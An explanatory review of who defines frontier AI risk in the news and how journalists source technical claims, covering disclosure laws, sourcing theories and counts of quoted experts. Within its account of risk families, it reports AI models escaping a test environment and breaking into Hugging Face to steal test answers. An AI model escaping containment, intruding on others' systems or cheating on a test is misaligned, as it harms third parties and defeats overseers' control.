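# Who Defines Frontier AI Risk in the News, and How Journalists Source Technical Claims About It

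## What frontier AI risk is, and who speaks to reporters about it

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models, which can write, program and operate a computer. *Frontier AI risk* is the large-scale harm that these models might cause. Hardly anyone outside the companies can look for signs of that harm directly, so the public and most lawmakers learn about it from the news. Reporters depend on *sources*, the people, organisations and documents whose statements a story relies on. Many of the sources who know the technical detail work for the companies, used to work for them, or advise or fund them.

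The origin of the term "frontier AI" is disputed. In Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), Brigitte Nerlich found the phrase in Chinese news reports from 2018, where it meant little more than advanced research. It took on its alarming sense in July 2023, when Markus Anderljung and many co-authors, a few of them at OpenAI, published a paper that defined frontier models by "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Within months the British government was using almost the same wording. Jack Stilgoe, an academic who took part in that autumn's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, complained that the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda" and that OpenAI had coined the term. Nerlich's search contradicts his claim about the coinage. His complaint about the agenda has more support, because company staff did help write a definition that a government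 then adopted, though most of the paper's co-authors worked elsewhere.

Legislators have since set numerical thresholds for frontier AI risk. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law's definition of "catastrophic risk" includes a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of 50 or more people, or to at least $1 billion in damage. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that such laws leave discrimination, surveillance and data misuse to other statutes. Headlines about "AI risk" can therefore refer to quite different harms, and much of the dispute over frontier AI reporting is about which harms deserve coverage.

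### Four families of risk

Four kinds of harm recur in company policies, laws and news stories: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI research.

Hacking is the easiest risk to picture. A model finds a flaw in widely used software and writes the code to exploit it, perhaps for a criminal who could not have done so alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment for governments that drew on more than 100 experts, cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

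The worry about biological weapons is that a model could coach an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices do this. A reporter in a hurry can easily misreport that result as a finding that the models do help, which would be a stronger claim.

Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with, in the words of Bengio and colleagues, "no clear path to regaining control". They judged in February 2026 that current systems could not yet do this. In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed an incident that shows, on a small scale, how loss of control might begin. During a test of their hacking skill, several of its models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company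 that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face's security team stopped the intrusion.

The fourth family of risks is indirect. If a company used thousands of copies of a model to design its successor, each generation would arrive sooner, and people would have less time to test it for the other three dangers.

Official lists of frontier AI risks differ slightly. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's safety framework, which sets out how the company will handle severe risks, covered biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, while Meta's left out self-improvement. The European Union's Code of Practice names four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, these include harmful manipulation but not faster AI research. A company has less reason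 to test for a risk that its framework omits, so it has fewer results to show reporters.

*Extinction risk* is the possibility that AI kills all or nearly all humans, the worst outcome any of the four might lead to. Many sources call it existential risk. It began appearing regularly in headlines in 2023, after company leaders and academics signed a statement about it.

### Why the evidence starts inside companies

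A reporter who wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon has no simple way of finding out. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a university cannot build its own copy to check. As Bengio and colleagues explain, developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how it performed on internal tests. They also have internal models more capable than the ones they sell. Some of their reasons for withholding this information are ordinary, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping the models secure.

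Test results mostly reach the public through the *system card* (or model card), a report that the developer publishes with a model. It describes how the company trained the model, which tests it ran before release, and what limitations it knows of. The developer picks the tests and decides how much detail to give. The card is still useful because it puts the company's claims on record, and outsiders who can use the model may be able to find errors in them. Outsiders cannot check claims this way when a company does not release the model.

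Legislators have begun to require some disclosure. According to Brookings, California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report, including the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments, before releasing a frontier model. Developers must also report serious incidents, including loss of control, to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). This requirement does not guarantee reporters access to the incident reports. Europe's Code of Practice asks developers for a detailed safety report on each of the most advanced models, but CSET notes that they need to publish only a summary, and only in limited circumstances.

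Unusually, the victim in the Hugging Face incident kept its own records. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July but did not know who was responsible until OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. One of the models was an internal prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. OpenAI deactivated it, encrypted it and closed it to its own researchers, so no outsider could rerun the test. On 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions at a media round table, saying that the investigation was still going on, Fortune (2026) reported. By the end of the month Hugging Face had published a 23-page account. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) compared it with OpenAI's much shorter update.

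OpenAI published its full 37-page report on 26 August. On the same day, two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis that they had needed the company's cooperation to write (Fortune, 2026). Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that their planned two days at OpenAI grew to six over three visits, and that they received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the analysis. The researchers said that they had also edited its emphasis and tone after hearing from the company, but that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed.

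After a computer break-in, someone other than the AI developer has logs and a reason to publish them. But when a model gives too much help with a pathogen in a laboratory test, the only account may come from the developer or an evaluator it has given access.

### The speakers

Nearly all the kinds of people who speak to reporters about frontier AI risk appear in one wire story of 27 September 2026, Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). The most prominent are the chief executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had each called their industry's best models dangerous and asked for regulation and independent testing. On 30 November, Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that the two companies' leaders were citing their own recent pauses in testing and releasing models as grounds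 for tighter rules.

Staff researchers know more of the detail than their chief executives, and the public usually hears from them through company papers and blog posts. Some employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also joined public campaigns to influence policy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). Former staff can speak more freely, but they know the models only as they were when they left. The best known in 2026 is Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September set off much of that autumn's coverage.

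Outside evaluators such as METR, Redwood Research and Transluce test a developer's models or review its evidence. They come closest to having seen the evidence without having produced it, but some of their contracts bar them from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Reuters has seen one such contract. Governments also have testers, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which examines models that companies submit voluntarily, and Britain's AI Security Institute.

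Academics disagree about the large dangers. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international report, and Geoffrey Hinton take them seriously, but Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor at the University of Sheffield, has said that there is "no existential threat or any evidence for one". Advocacy groups, some run by former staff of AI companies, campaign for slower development or stricter law. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, leads one of these groups and told the Associated Press that he had counselled Coxon before the resignation.

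Critics charge that talk of extinction is exaggerated and that it is self-serving. On the first charge, Sharkey says such talk draws attention away from systems that already treat people unfairly, and David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, calls it fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". On the second, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the investment-data firm PitchBook, argued that the big companies were using safety to shut out smaller rivals before selling shares to the public. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that existential risk was drawing attention from dangers that exist today, such as AI in weapons. Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for years. Evidence about what models can do helps in judging the first charge but does much less to settle the second, because a company may profit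 from a warning that is also true.

People also move between these roles. Conrad Stosz led CAISI before he joined Transluce, which has tested models with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Apart from company spokespeople, the Associated Press interviewed and named five commentators. Two had worked at OpenAI, two had come from government testing bodies, and the fifth was Rolfes. Only Shoker held a university post, a fellowship at Berkeley. It is hard for reporters to find someone who understands the models and has never worked with a developer or an official tester.

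### From announcement to story

Most stories about a technical claim begin with an announcement, such as a new model, a study or a company statement about an incident. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, Felix Simon, who studies journalism at Oxford, said reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. Marisa Porto, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina, said the follow-up is missing because newsrooms have moved on by the time anyone could say whether a product worked.

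Stories can also begin with a tip. Anonymous sources told Reuters about negotiations over what evaluators may publish, and Reuters then asked the companies about them. The companies disputed parts of the account.

Companies can also influence which reporters get information first. An *exclusive* is material, such as an interview, a leaked document or an early look at a model, that only one outlet has for at least a few hours. An *embargo* gives reporters early access on condition that they wait until a set time to publish. For example, a company might send a paper to ten reporters on Monday on condition that nobody publishes before Wednesday morning. The reporters get two days to read it and call people about it, which helps when the paper is long and technical, and the company has a say in which reporters get that extra time.

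Next the reporter asks outsiders for comment, but on frontier risk this check is often weak. People who have seen the evidence may be under contract. The rest must judge from the same document the reporter has, often within hours. Brett Neely, an editor who oversees AI coverage at the American broadcaster NPR, admitted in NPR's *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story* that his team did not grasp the gravity of the Hugging Face incident at first. He said the information was coming out "in dribs and drabs" and that it took a few days to reach a response he felt good about.

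OpenAI's statement of 21 July called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. It did not use the word "rogue". The next day, the German broadcaster DW published *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), a headline that attributed the word to the company. "Rogue" is a fair description of software that breaks out of its test environment, but it suggests rebellion, whereas OpenAI described models pursuing a narrow goal much too hard.

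News outlets also reuse one another's reporting. The DW piece drew on the Associated Press, AFP and Reuters, news agencies whose copy many outlets run. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) is another site's write-up of Reuters' October story on evaluators, and it gives Reuters full credit. This practice is normal and honest, but a reader who sees the same claim in four places may be reading the work of a single reporter.

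Details can become less clear as news outlets repeat them. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* relayed a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI learned of the break-in only after Hugging Face had contained it. OpenAI had said in its own statement that its security team discovered the activity internally. Both can be true, since OpenAI gave no date for the discovery, but a reader would have to compare the two texts to notice the difference.

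### The question, and the evidence on it

Who defines frontier AI risk for the public, and how well can reporters check the technical claims they repeat? Several kinds of evidence help answer these questions, but none is enough alone.

- Theories of news sourcing explain how one source's first account can become the one that everybody else must answer, which researchers call primary definition. They tell an investigator where to look.
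- Counts of who is quoted show whether a few people or one sector supply most of the voices. A much-quoted person may still have had little effect on what a story claimed.
- Content analyses, which sample news stories and code their features by fixed rules, show which risks get space and in what tone.
- Surveys and interviews give reporters' own accounts of how they find sources and what they feel able to judge, with the usual limits of self-description.
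- Traced cases follow a single claim from its first document to its last copy. They are the best evidence on who checked what, but the famous cases that people choose to trace may not be typical.
- Records of money and access show who had the means and a motive to influence coverage. Whether the influence worked is a separate matter.
- Experiments can show that a particular message changes readers' minds, usually under artificial conditions. Polls track opinion in the real world, where it is much harder to say what moved it.

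## Why some sources get to define a problem: the theories

The idea of a *primary definer*, a source whose first account others must answer, comes from a study of crime news. British newspapers reported a wave of "mugging" in 1972 and 1973, and Hall, Critcher and colleagues (1978) asked in *Policing the Crisis* how one kind of street robbery had become a national emergency. They attributed much of this to ordinary newsroom habits and explicitly rejected the idea that a conspiracy of owners and ministers was behind the stories.

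### How a first account takes hold

Newspapers must come out on time, so editors like events announced in advance, such as court hearings and press conferences. Institutions that stage such events regularly become regular sources. Reporters also want to be impartial, so they separate fact from opinion and rely for facts on people with recognised standing, whom Hall and colleagues called accredited sources. Members of parliament have standing because voters elected them, and union leaders because they represent organised workers. Experts have standing because the public takes them to pursue knowledge without a stake in the result. That assumption is doubtful in frontier AI, because the years a researcher spends training models at OpenAI or Anthropic provide both expertise and a stake in the result.

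Accredited sources speak first, so they supply the first interpretation, and events are hard to understand without one. Hall's *The 'Structured Communication' of Events* gives the example of a military coup. Pictures of a bombed parliament show viewers what happened but not why. If the newsreader adds that a strong government has stepped in to correct inflation, viewers get an explanation that is also one side's case.

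Hall and colleagues write that the first interpretation then "commands the field". Their clearest example is the British argument over race relations, which had become an argument about numbers. Liberals who showed that their opponents had exaggerated the number of black immigrants won that point, but they also unintentionally accepted that the number was what mattered. Anyone who wanted to discuss something else seemed to be avoiding the problem.

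Arguments about extinction from AI can follow the same pattern. When Noel Sharkey says there is no existential threat, he contradicts the people who raised it, but the story is still about whether AI will kill everyone. He would rather discuss unfair treatment by systems already in use, but the story presents this as a complaint that everybody else has the wrong topic.

Some sources that define a problem also produce the evidence for it. Early in 1972, months before the press took up mugging, plain-clothes police squads were making arrests on the London Underground. In one case a court convicted four young black men of attempted theft and assaulting the police, and they served eight months before an appeal freed them. The alleged attempted theft was pickpocketing, which involves no force, but the squads treated such suspects as members of mugging gangs. Hall and colleagues argued that a squad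 set up to find muggers was almost certain to produce more muggings. AI companies are in a comparable position because they choose which dangers to test for.

Newspapers reword what definers tell them. In 1973 the Chief Inspector of Constabulary reported, in sober language, that violent crime had aroused justifiable concern. The *Daily Mirror* turned this into a headline about "Aggro Britain" and the mindless violence of bully boys. Hall and colleagues thought such rewording made an official view feel like everyone's own. It can also change a story in ways the source didn't want, as the "rogue" headline did with OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in.

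### Whom people believe

The idea of accredited sources rests on a habit that the American sociologist Howard Becker called the *hierarchy of credibility*. People assume that those at the top of an organisation know more about it than those at the bottom, and believe them accordingly. *Whose Side Are We On?* (Becker, 1967) examines when people accuse sociologists of bias. A sociologist who takes prisoners' complaints seriously will anger the prison's administrators, while one who repeats the administrators' account is seldom accused of bias.

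Hammersley explains in *Which side was Becker on?* that the hierarchy holds only under certain conditions. In settings where subordinates disagree with their superiors privately but have not organised, few people question the ranking. Becker called a setting "political" when subordinates have mobilised and publicise their own version. People then disagree about who is most credible, and one or both sides make accusations of bias.

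Frontier AI is now political in Becker's sense, because current and former employees campaign in public and a presidential adviser disputes their warnings. A chief executive's word no longer settles whether the danger is real, but it may still settle what happened inside the company, since few other people were there.

Becker, as Hammersley quotes him, also warned that tracing an argument to the interests of the person who made it does not prove the argument false. Likewise, even if AI companies' warnings are self-serving, that does not prove them false.

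### Rivals, leaks and lost standing

The most damaging criticism of primary definition came from the sociologist Philip Schlesinger, who had earlier studied the BBC's newsroom. In *Rethinking the Sociology of Journalism* (1990), he objected that Hall and colleagues had treated primary definition as something powerful institutions simply possess. Official sources often contradict one another, and then it is unclear which is the primary definer. Ministers brief reporters off the record, so a researcher who looks only at named sources may miss the person who started the story. An institution's standing can also change. *Policing the Crisis* treated the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, as an established voice on industrial matters, but within a few years Margaret Thatcher's government had shut it out of policy-making.

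Schlesinger argued that scholars had been too "media-centric". He wanted them to study how sources plan and compete for coverage, and to treat primary definition as something a source achieves or fails to achieve. Benson repeated the warning about media-centrism in *Bringing the Sociology of Media Back In* (2004). *News Sources in the Sociology of the Media* (2024) still found the field media-centric, and criticized it for small-scale studies that ignore the wider society around the newsroom.

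Challengers sometimes win, even from a very weak position. *The Journalist, Folk Devil* (Lashmar, 2013) recounts Mary de Young's research on American day-care workers in the 1980s. Hundreds of them were accused of abusing children in satanic rituals, but investigators found no evidence for it. The workers organised and fought back with their own publicity. Lashmar also cites Angela McRobbie and Sarah Thornton, who argued in 1995 that radical pressure groups had weakened the traditional moral authorities' hold on the press.

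Lashmar was a reporter in Britain when *Policing the Crisis* came out, and he remembers journalism as more varied than the book describes. Reporters start with stories, he says, and rarely know what effect a story will have. Part of this objection fails, because Hall and colleagues never claimed that reporters intend the result. His better point is that scholars of press panics hardly ever asked reporters how they worked.

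Hall and colleagues had already answered some of the criticism in the 1978 book. They wrote that newspapers compete to be first and often want to find out what officials would rather keep quiet. They also allowed that an organised opponent with public standing can get a rival definition into the news, but expected such an opponent to do better by arguing within the terms already set. Officials could label a fragmented group extremist with little risk of an effective reply.

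Institutions that make regular announcements and can vouch for facts still start with an advantage, because reporters have deadlines. That advantage doesn't always let them set a lasting definition of the problem, and the test is whether their opponents end up using their terms. Speaking first is not enough to define a problem. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the July 2026 break-in, but reporters only got the story about AI models escaping from a test from OpenAI's statement.

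### When the powerful disagree

Disagreements among official sources may affect who else gets into the news. In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), the American political scientist W. Lance Bennett proposed that journalists "index" the range of views in their stories to the range of views among officials who can influence the outcome. On this theory, outside critics get a hearing while Congress is divided and fade from the news once it agrees, however many members of the public share their opinion.

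At a breakfast with Tom Brokaw, then the anchor of NBC's evening news, Bennett complained that NBC had almost stopped covering El Salvador after Congress stopped fighting over it. Brokaw, frustrated, asked what the media were supposed to do once Congress had fallen silent.

Bennett tested the idea on *New York Times* coverage of US support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. For about three years a majority in the House resisted President Reagan's requests for military aid. In the spring of 1986 a White House campaign painted vulnerable members as soft on communism, and the House gave way. Coders recorded who voiced each opinion, and which side it favoured, in summaries of 2,148 news and opinion pieces from January 1983 to October 1986. Of the 889 opinions in news stories, 604 came from US government sources and only 139 from other Americans, including opinion polls.

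Bennett then split the period into 17 intervals and compared the congressional opposition reported on the news pages with the opposition on the editorial pages. The two had a correlation of 0.63 on one measure and 0.76 on another, where 1 would be a perfect match. As the House gave way, congressional opposition fell from 19% of the opinions in the news to 5%, and opposition on the editorial pages also fell to the bottom of its range. Public opposition had averaged almost 60%, according to the Harris poll.

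The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one newspaper and one policy. Bennett measured the mood of Congress through the paper's own news pages, so a general loss of interest at the *Times* could have lowered both figures. The two measures behind the 0.76 correlation also share a denominator, which can create some correlation by itself. The 1986 episode is more persuasive than the coefficients, because Congress faced a large decision and editorial criticism fell anyway.

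Indexing has exceptions. Bennett noted that protesters do get into the news, usually in stories that make them look disreputable, and that reporters include more voices when officials are in disarray. He expected indexing to be most consistent in coverage of military decisions, foreign affairs, trade and economic policy.

Bennett wrote about governments, so applying his idea to frontier AI means deciding whose disagreement counts. Company leaders have much of the information and make many of the decisions that officials control in foreign policy. If reporters index their coverage to these leaders, a public quarrel between two companies over whether a model is dangerous should bring more academics and campaigners into the news. When OpenAI and Anthropic both call for regulation, as they did in September 2026, coverage should narrow to how to regulate. The White House complicates this because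 David Sacks, from inside government circles, disputes the danger itself. Reporters may index to both company leaders and officials.

### Stories at a discount

Powerful sources can also make their version of a problem cheaper to report by providing an *information subsidy*, which is ready-made material such as a press release or an arranged interview. The term comes from Oscar Gandy's *Beyond Agenda Setting* (1982), a book on how corporations, officials, politicians and consumer advocates used the media to influence policy on science, technology and social services. *Oral History of Oscar H. Gandy, Jr* (Pooley, 2019) describes the concept as a way that organisations with resources help shape the news.

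Gandy's reasoning is economic. Suppose a reporter could spend two days phoning laboratories about a new model, or two hours turning a company's summary and interview into a story. The company has paid for most of the work on the second story. This is not bribery, and the story may be accurate. But over a year, a busy newsroom will run more of the stories that others have partly paid for, and organisations differ greatly in how much they can pay. Readers see only the reporter's name. Decades later, Gandy wrote in *Toward a Political Economy of Framing* that scholars had accepted subsidies as a way to assess the relative power of participants in policy-making.

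Newsrooms reject many information subsidies. *Information Subsidy and Agenda-Building in Local Television News* tracked the material that reached an Indianapolis television station over four weeks in 1987. Producers and assignment editors discarded more than three-quarters of it in the first round of selection. They kept information from non-profit organisations and interest groups most often, and information from government and business least often. These results suggest that money does not simply buy coverage.

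A station's staff can judge for themselves whether a charity's event deserves a camera crew, but a reporter who receives a claim about a model's skill in virology has far less basis for judging it. Survival rates, the share of press releases that make it into the news, also don't account for volume. A company that sends out ten times as many releases as a charity can get more airtime even if editors reject a larger share of them.

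### Willingness to speak, and what a speaker knows

Some sources become prominent without an institution promoting them. In *The Visible Scientists* (1977), Rae Goodell looked at people such as the anthropologist Margaret Mead, the chemist Linus Pauling and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, whom American reporters called repeatedly. They worked on topics in the news, spoke well, had colourful personalities and did not avoid controversy. Their sound scientific reputations mainly qualified them as sources. Beyond that, readiness to speak mattered more than research standing, and visible scientists often spoke on matters outside their own fields.

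Goodell's account suggests that ties to AI companies don't always bring attention. Company researchers may need permission to give interviews, while chief executives, former staff and professors can talk to reporters directly. A professor may therefore get more news coverage than a better-informed company researcher just by being available.

A source's availability to journalists is separate from what the source knows. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work of a field, from *interactional expertise*, the ability to talk fluently with those who do it. Collins had spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves. In a test reported in 2006, he and a physicist answered the same technical questions, and nine specialists tried to pick out the physicist. Seven could not decide and two chose Collins.

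A reporter who covers one subject for years might reach that level. According to Collins and Evans, only reading papers is much less reliable, because an outsider cannot tell which papers the specialists have stopped taking seriously.

Many claims about frontier risk need contributory expertise from two fields at once. Whether a model could help someone make a virus depends on how the model behaves and on what goes wrong in a laboratory, where a written recipe is seldom enough. A computer scientist who can explain the model's behavior may know no more virology than the reporter, and readers of a news story can't tell this from the label "AI expert".

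### Doubt at different distances

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, Donald MacKenzie concluded that the people who know a technology best are not the surest about it. The United States tested its long-range missiles by firing them from California towards a Pacific atoll. In a war they would have flown north over the Arctic, so any figure for their wartime accuracy rested on a judgement that the test results would apply to that route.

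MacKenzie sketched how doubt about such figures varied with a person's distance from the work. The people who built the guidance systems and produced the figures knew their weak points and had doubts. Opponents of the missile programme, including people committed to rival weapons, also had doubts. Doubt was lowest in between, among people who were committed to the programme and used its figures but hadn't produced them. He called this dip the *certainty trough*.

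The certainty trough is a sketch based on one technology, and later work suggests that its account of the people closest to the technology can be wrong. Myanna Lahsen, who studied climate modellers, argued in 2005 that some grew so attached to their simulations that they were less critical of the models than scientists who worked with observations were.

Insiders who warn about AI only partly fit the certainty trough. They doubt that their company's tests would catch a dangerous model or that its safeguards would hold, as the theory predicts for people close to the work. But many of them are also confident that models will soon be powerful enough for such a failure to be catastrophic, and many outside academics are far less sure of that.

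Insiders may have good reason for that confidence, since they see models that nobody else can use. They may also have joined the company because they already held the belief, and like-minded colleagues may have strengthened it. Reporters cannot easily tell which, partly because staff who see no cause for alarm have little reason to resign in public, so reporters mostly hear from those who have something to warn about.

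Sources in the middle of the certainty trough deserve as much suspicion as those at either end. Investors, customers and ministers who rely on a company's test results but did not run the tests are the most likely to sound certain that a model is safe.

### Predictions that evidence could refute

If reporters rely on accredited sources, a few people and organisations should supply most of the quotations about frontier AI risk. Counting quotations can test this. But reporters on every technical subject have sources they quote often, so the count should be compared with one for news about another subject, such as nuclear power or new medicines. Frequent quotation makes sources primary definers only if their critics argue in those sources' terms.

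Company ties should make a person more visible in the news, because they bring inside knowledge, a press office and credibility. Goodell's work offers a rival explanation, that visibility depends on reputation and willingness to speak, so a fair test compares people who are similar in both. If academics without company ties appear as often as researchers with them in that comparison, the prediction fails.

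Indexing implies that public disagreement between company leaders leads journalists to give outside critics a larger share of quotations. A dramatic incident could start a dispute and draw in critics at the same time, so testing this claim requires checking which came first. If critics gain space before the companies start to disagree, the causation runs opposite to what indexing implies.

Information subsidies should matter most where reporters know least. Stories about laboratory tests of dangerous capabilities should therefore stay closer to a company's wording than stories about a chatbot that any reporter can try, and general reporters should follow that wording more closely than specialists do. If specialists follow it just as closely, lack of knowledge is the wrong explanation, and deadlines or the fear of losing access are more likely ones.

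## Who is quoted: studies that count sources

Researchers who count sources in AI news have to decide whether to count people or quotations, whether to include passing mentions, and how to classify a professor who is also paid by Google. These choices change the results, and studies have made them differently. A percentage from one study therefore means little unless the reader knows how its sources were counted, and percentages from two studies are seldom comparable.

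### Six British outlets in 2018

*An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 factsheet by Brennen and Nielsen published by Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, is the source count that later researchers cite most. It covers eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles dealt with industry products, announcements and initiatives, from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots. Industry supplied 33% of the unique sources, most of them chief executives or other senior managers. Academics supplied about 17%, and government supplied about a sixth as many as industry.

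When a study counts unique sources, a person quoted six times in one story counts once. This keeps a long interview from dominating the count, but it also hides how much space each source got. A chief executive quoted for ten paragraphs counts the same as a lecturer quoted for one line.

The 33% figure changed as people repeated it. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, a news summary of the factsheet, reported it as the share of *articles* that relied on industry sources. That is a different claim, because if most articles quote several people, industry could supply a third of the sources and still appear in well over half of the articles. The researchers later restated the result as a share of unique sources, which is the version to use.

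A third of the sources is also less than the word "dominated" suggests. Industry was the largest single group, but by subtraction roughly 45% of the sources came from outside industry, academia and government. According to the summary, 12% of the articles referred to Elon Musk. That figure shows how often he was mentioned but very little about whose account of AI the papers adopted, because an article can mention him without quoting him and his companies make news of their own.

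### Which academics reporters use

Academics seem like a natural check on what companies say, so Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) next asked, in *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, which academics get into the news. They used Google Scholar profiles, which list researchers' papers and citations, to find the 150 most cited people in each of the UK and the US who had an academic email address and described themselves as specialists in AI, machine learning, deep learning or neural networks. They then searched a news database for each name, together with AI keywords, in 34 British and 80 American outlets from September 1980 to September 2019. They removed Alan Turing, who had hundreds of mentions but died in 1954, and one British scholar whose data they could not trust, which left 149 people in the British sample.

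The ten most mentioned scholars received 76.9% of all press mentions in Britain and 70% in the US. Citations of the same scholars were much less concentrated. The ten most cited British scholars held 27.4% of their group's citations, and the ten most cited Americans held 20.2%. More than half of the scholars in each country had no press mentions in 39 years, although together they held more than half of the citations.

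The most mentioned and most cited scholars were mostly different people. The ten most mentioned British scholars had only 9.1% of the citations, and the ten most cited had only 7.5% of the mentions. Across both countries, 12 people had more than 30 mentions each and together accounted for 64.1% of all mentions. Nine of the 12 had strong ties to industry, and two were philosophers.

Brennen and colleagues found no statistically significant relation between a scholar's citations and news mentions, but this is weak evidence that citations don't matter. The sample included only highly cited scholars, so reporters may still be much less likely to call a little-cited one. The statistical model also estimated the effect of one extra citation, which rounds to zero even if several thousand extra citations would matter, and the British result only just missed the usual threshold for significance. The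 raw shares are better evidence, with the ten most cited Americans receiving a fifth of the citations but 3.6% of the mentions.

### A worked example: eight times or thirty-five?

Brennen and colleagues counted a scholar as having an industry affiliation only if they could find clear paid employment at a for-profit company. A stake in a small start-up did not count. By this rule, 49 scholars, 16% of the two samples, had industry ties. These scholars received 64.8% of all mentions and 18.3% of the citations.

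In Britain, the 20 scholars with industry ties received 56.6% of the mentions, or 2.83% each, while the other 129 received 43.4%, or 0.34% each. Scholars with industry ties were therefore mentioned 8.4 times as often on average. The same calculation for the US gives 10.7 times.

| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Scholars with industry ties | 20 of 149 | 29 of 150 |
| Their share of all mentions | 56.6% | 71.9% |
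| Average share per scholar with ties | 2.83% | 2.48% |
| Average share per scholar without ties | 0.34% | 0.23% |
| Ratio of the two averages | 8.4 | 10.7 |
| Multiplier from the regression | 34.6 | 20.6 |
| 95% range for that multiplier | 11 to 108 | 9 to 48 |

Yet the factsheet's headline result is that scholars with industry ties get 34.6 times as many mentions as scholars without them in Britain, and 20.6 times as many in the US. Both pairs of numbers can be right because they measure different things. The ratios of 8.4 and 10.7 compare the two groups' averages without adjusting for other differences between the scholars. The larger numbers come from a regression, a statistical model that estimates what an industry tie adds among scholars who are alike in citations, gender, field and years since first publication.

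Controlling for those other traits can make the industry effect larger. In the model, each additional year of career raised a scholar's expected mentions by about 7% in Britain and 8% in the US. British scholars outside computer science had nearly five times as many mentions as those in it. If the scholars without industry ties include some well-known physicists and philosophers who have published for 40 years, while those with ties are mostly mid-career computer scientists, the veterans raise their group's plain average and the gap between the groups looks modest. The regression attributes the veterans' mentions to their long careers and their fields, which leaves a larger gap to attribute to industry ties.

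The difference in career length need not be large, because yearly percentage increases compound. At 8% a year, nine more years doubles the expected mentions, which is roughly the ratio of 20.6 to 10.7. Explaining the British gap this way would require a difference of about 21 years, or a smaller one combined with the effect of field. Brennen and colleagues do not publish the career lengths of the two groups, so this explanation is likely but unproved. Their choice of regression may also contribute. They used a negative binomial model, which suits counts where a few cases are much larger than the rest, and it gives those cases less weight than an average does.

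The multipliers are also very uncertain. The British estimate is that industry academics get 35 times the coverage, but the last row of the table, calculated from the published standard errors, shows that the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 108. It would be safer for a journalist to report that industry academics in the sample had eight to eleven times as many mentions per head, because that describes the sample directly.

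### Does the company job bring the coverage?

Scholars with industry ties were mentioned more often, which fits the prediction that company links make people more visible, but the 2019 data cannot establish the cause. Brennen and colleagues recorded whether each scholar had a company job at the time of the study, but counted mentions back to 1980. A professor quoted in newspapers for 20 years before joining Google would have all those mentions credited to industry. They also point out that technology companies hire prominent academics, so the coverage may sometimes have led to the job.

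Some people in the sample are also quoted or named because their companies are in the news. Brennen and colleagues give the example of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, who has an academic email address on his Google Scholar profile. When DeepMind announces a result, reporters name him because the story is about his company, whether or not they consider him an independent judge of AI.

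Goodell's explanation, that reporters go to people who have a reputation and are willing to talk, also remains possible. Citations and career length are rough proxies for reputation, but the study doesn't measure how readily people respond to reporters.

Even so, the 2019 result suggests that the 2018 count, which counted academics separately from industry, may understate industry's share of sources. In the later British sample, 56.6% of mentions went to academics with company jobs. If the same proportion held among the academics in the 2018 articles, about 10 of their 17 percentage points would move to industry, raising its share from 33% to about 43%. That is probably close to the upper limit, because the 2019 study left out less-cited academics, who are less likely to have company jobs.

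### Why reporters return to the same people

Brennen and colleagues also interviewed 17 British technology journalists, most of whom spoke anonymously. The journalists said they returned to the same sources mostly to save time. Finding a new source takes hours and may not produce a usable quotation, whereas a proven one will say something clear before the deadline. One journalist admitted that reporters who find a fluent speaker "stick to them for maybe too long". Another said that their outlet had begun recording the gender of its sources because "you always end up going back to certain people".

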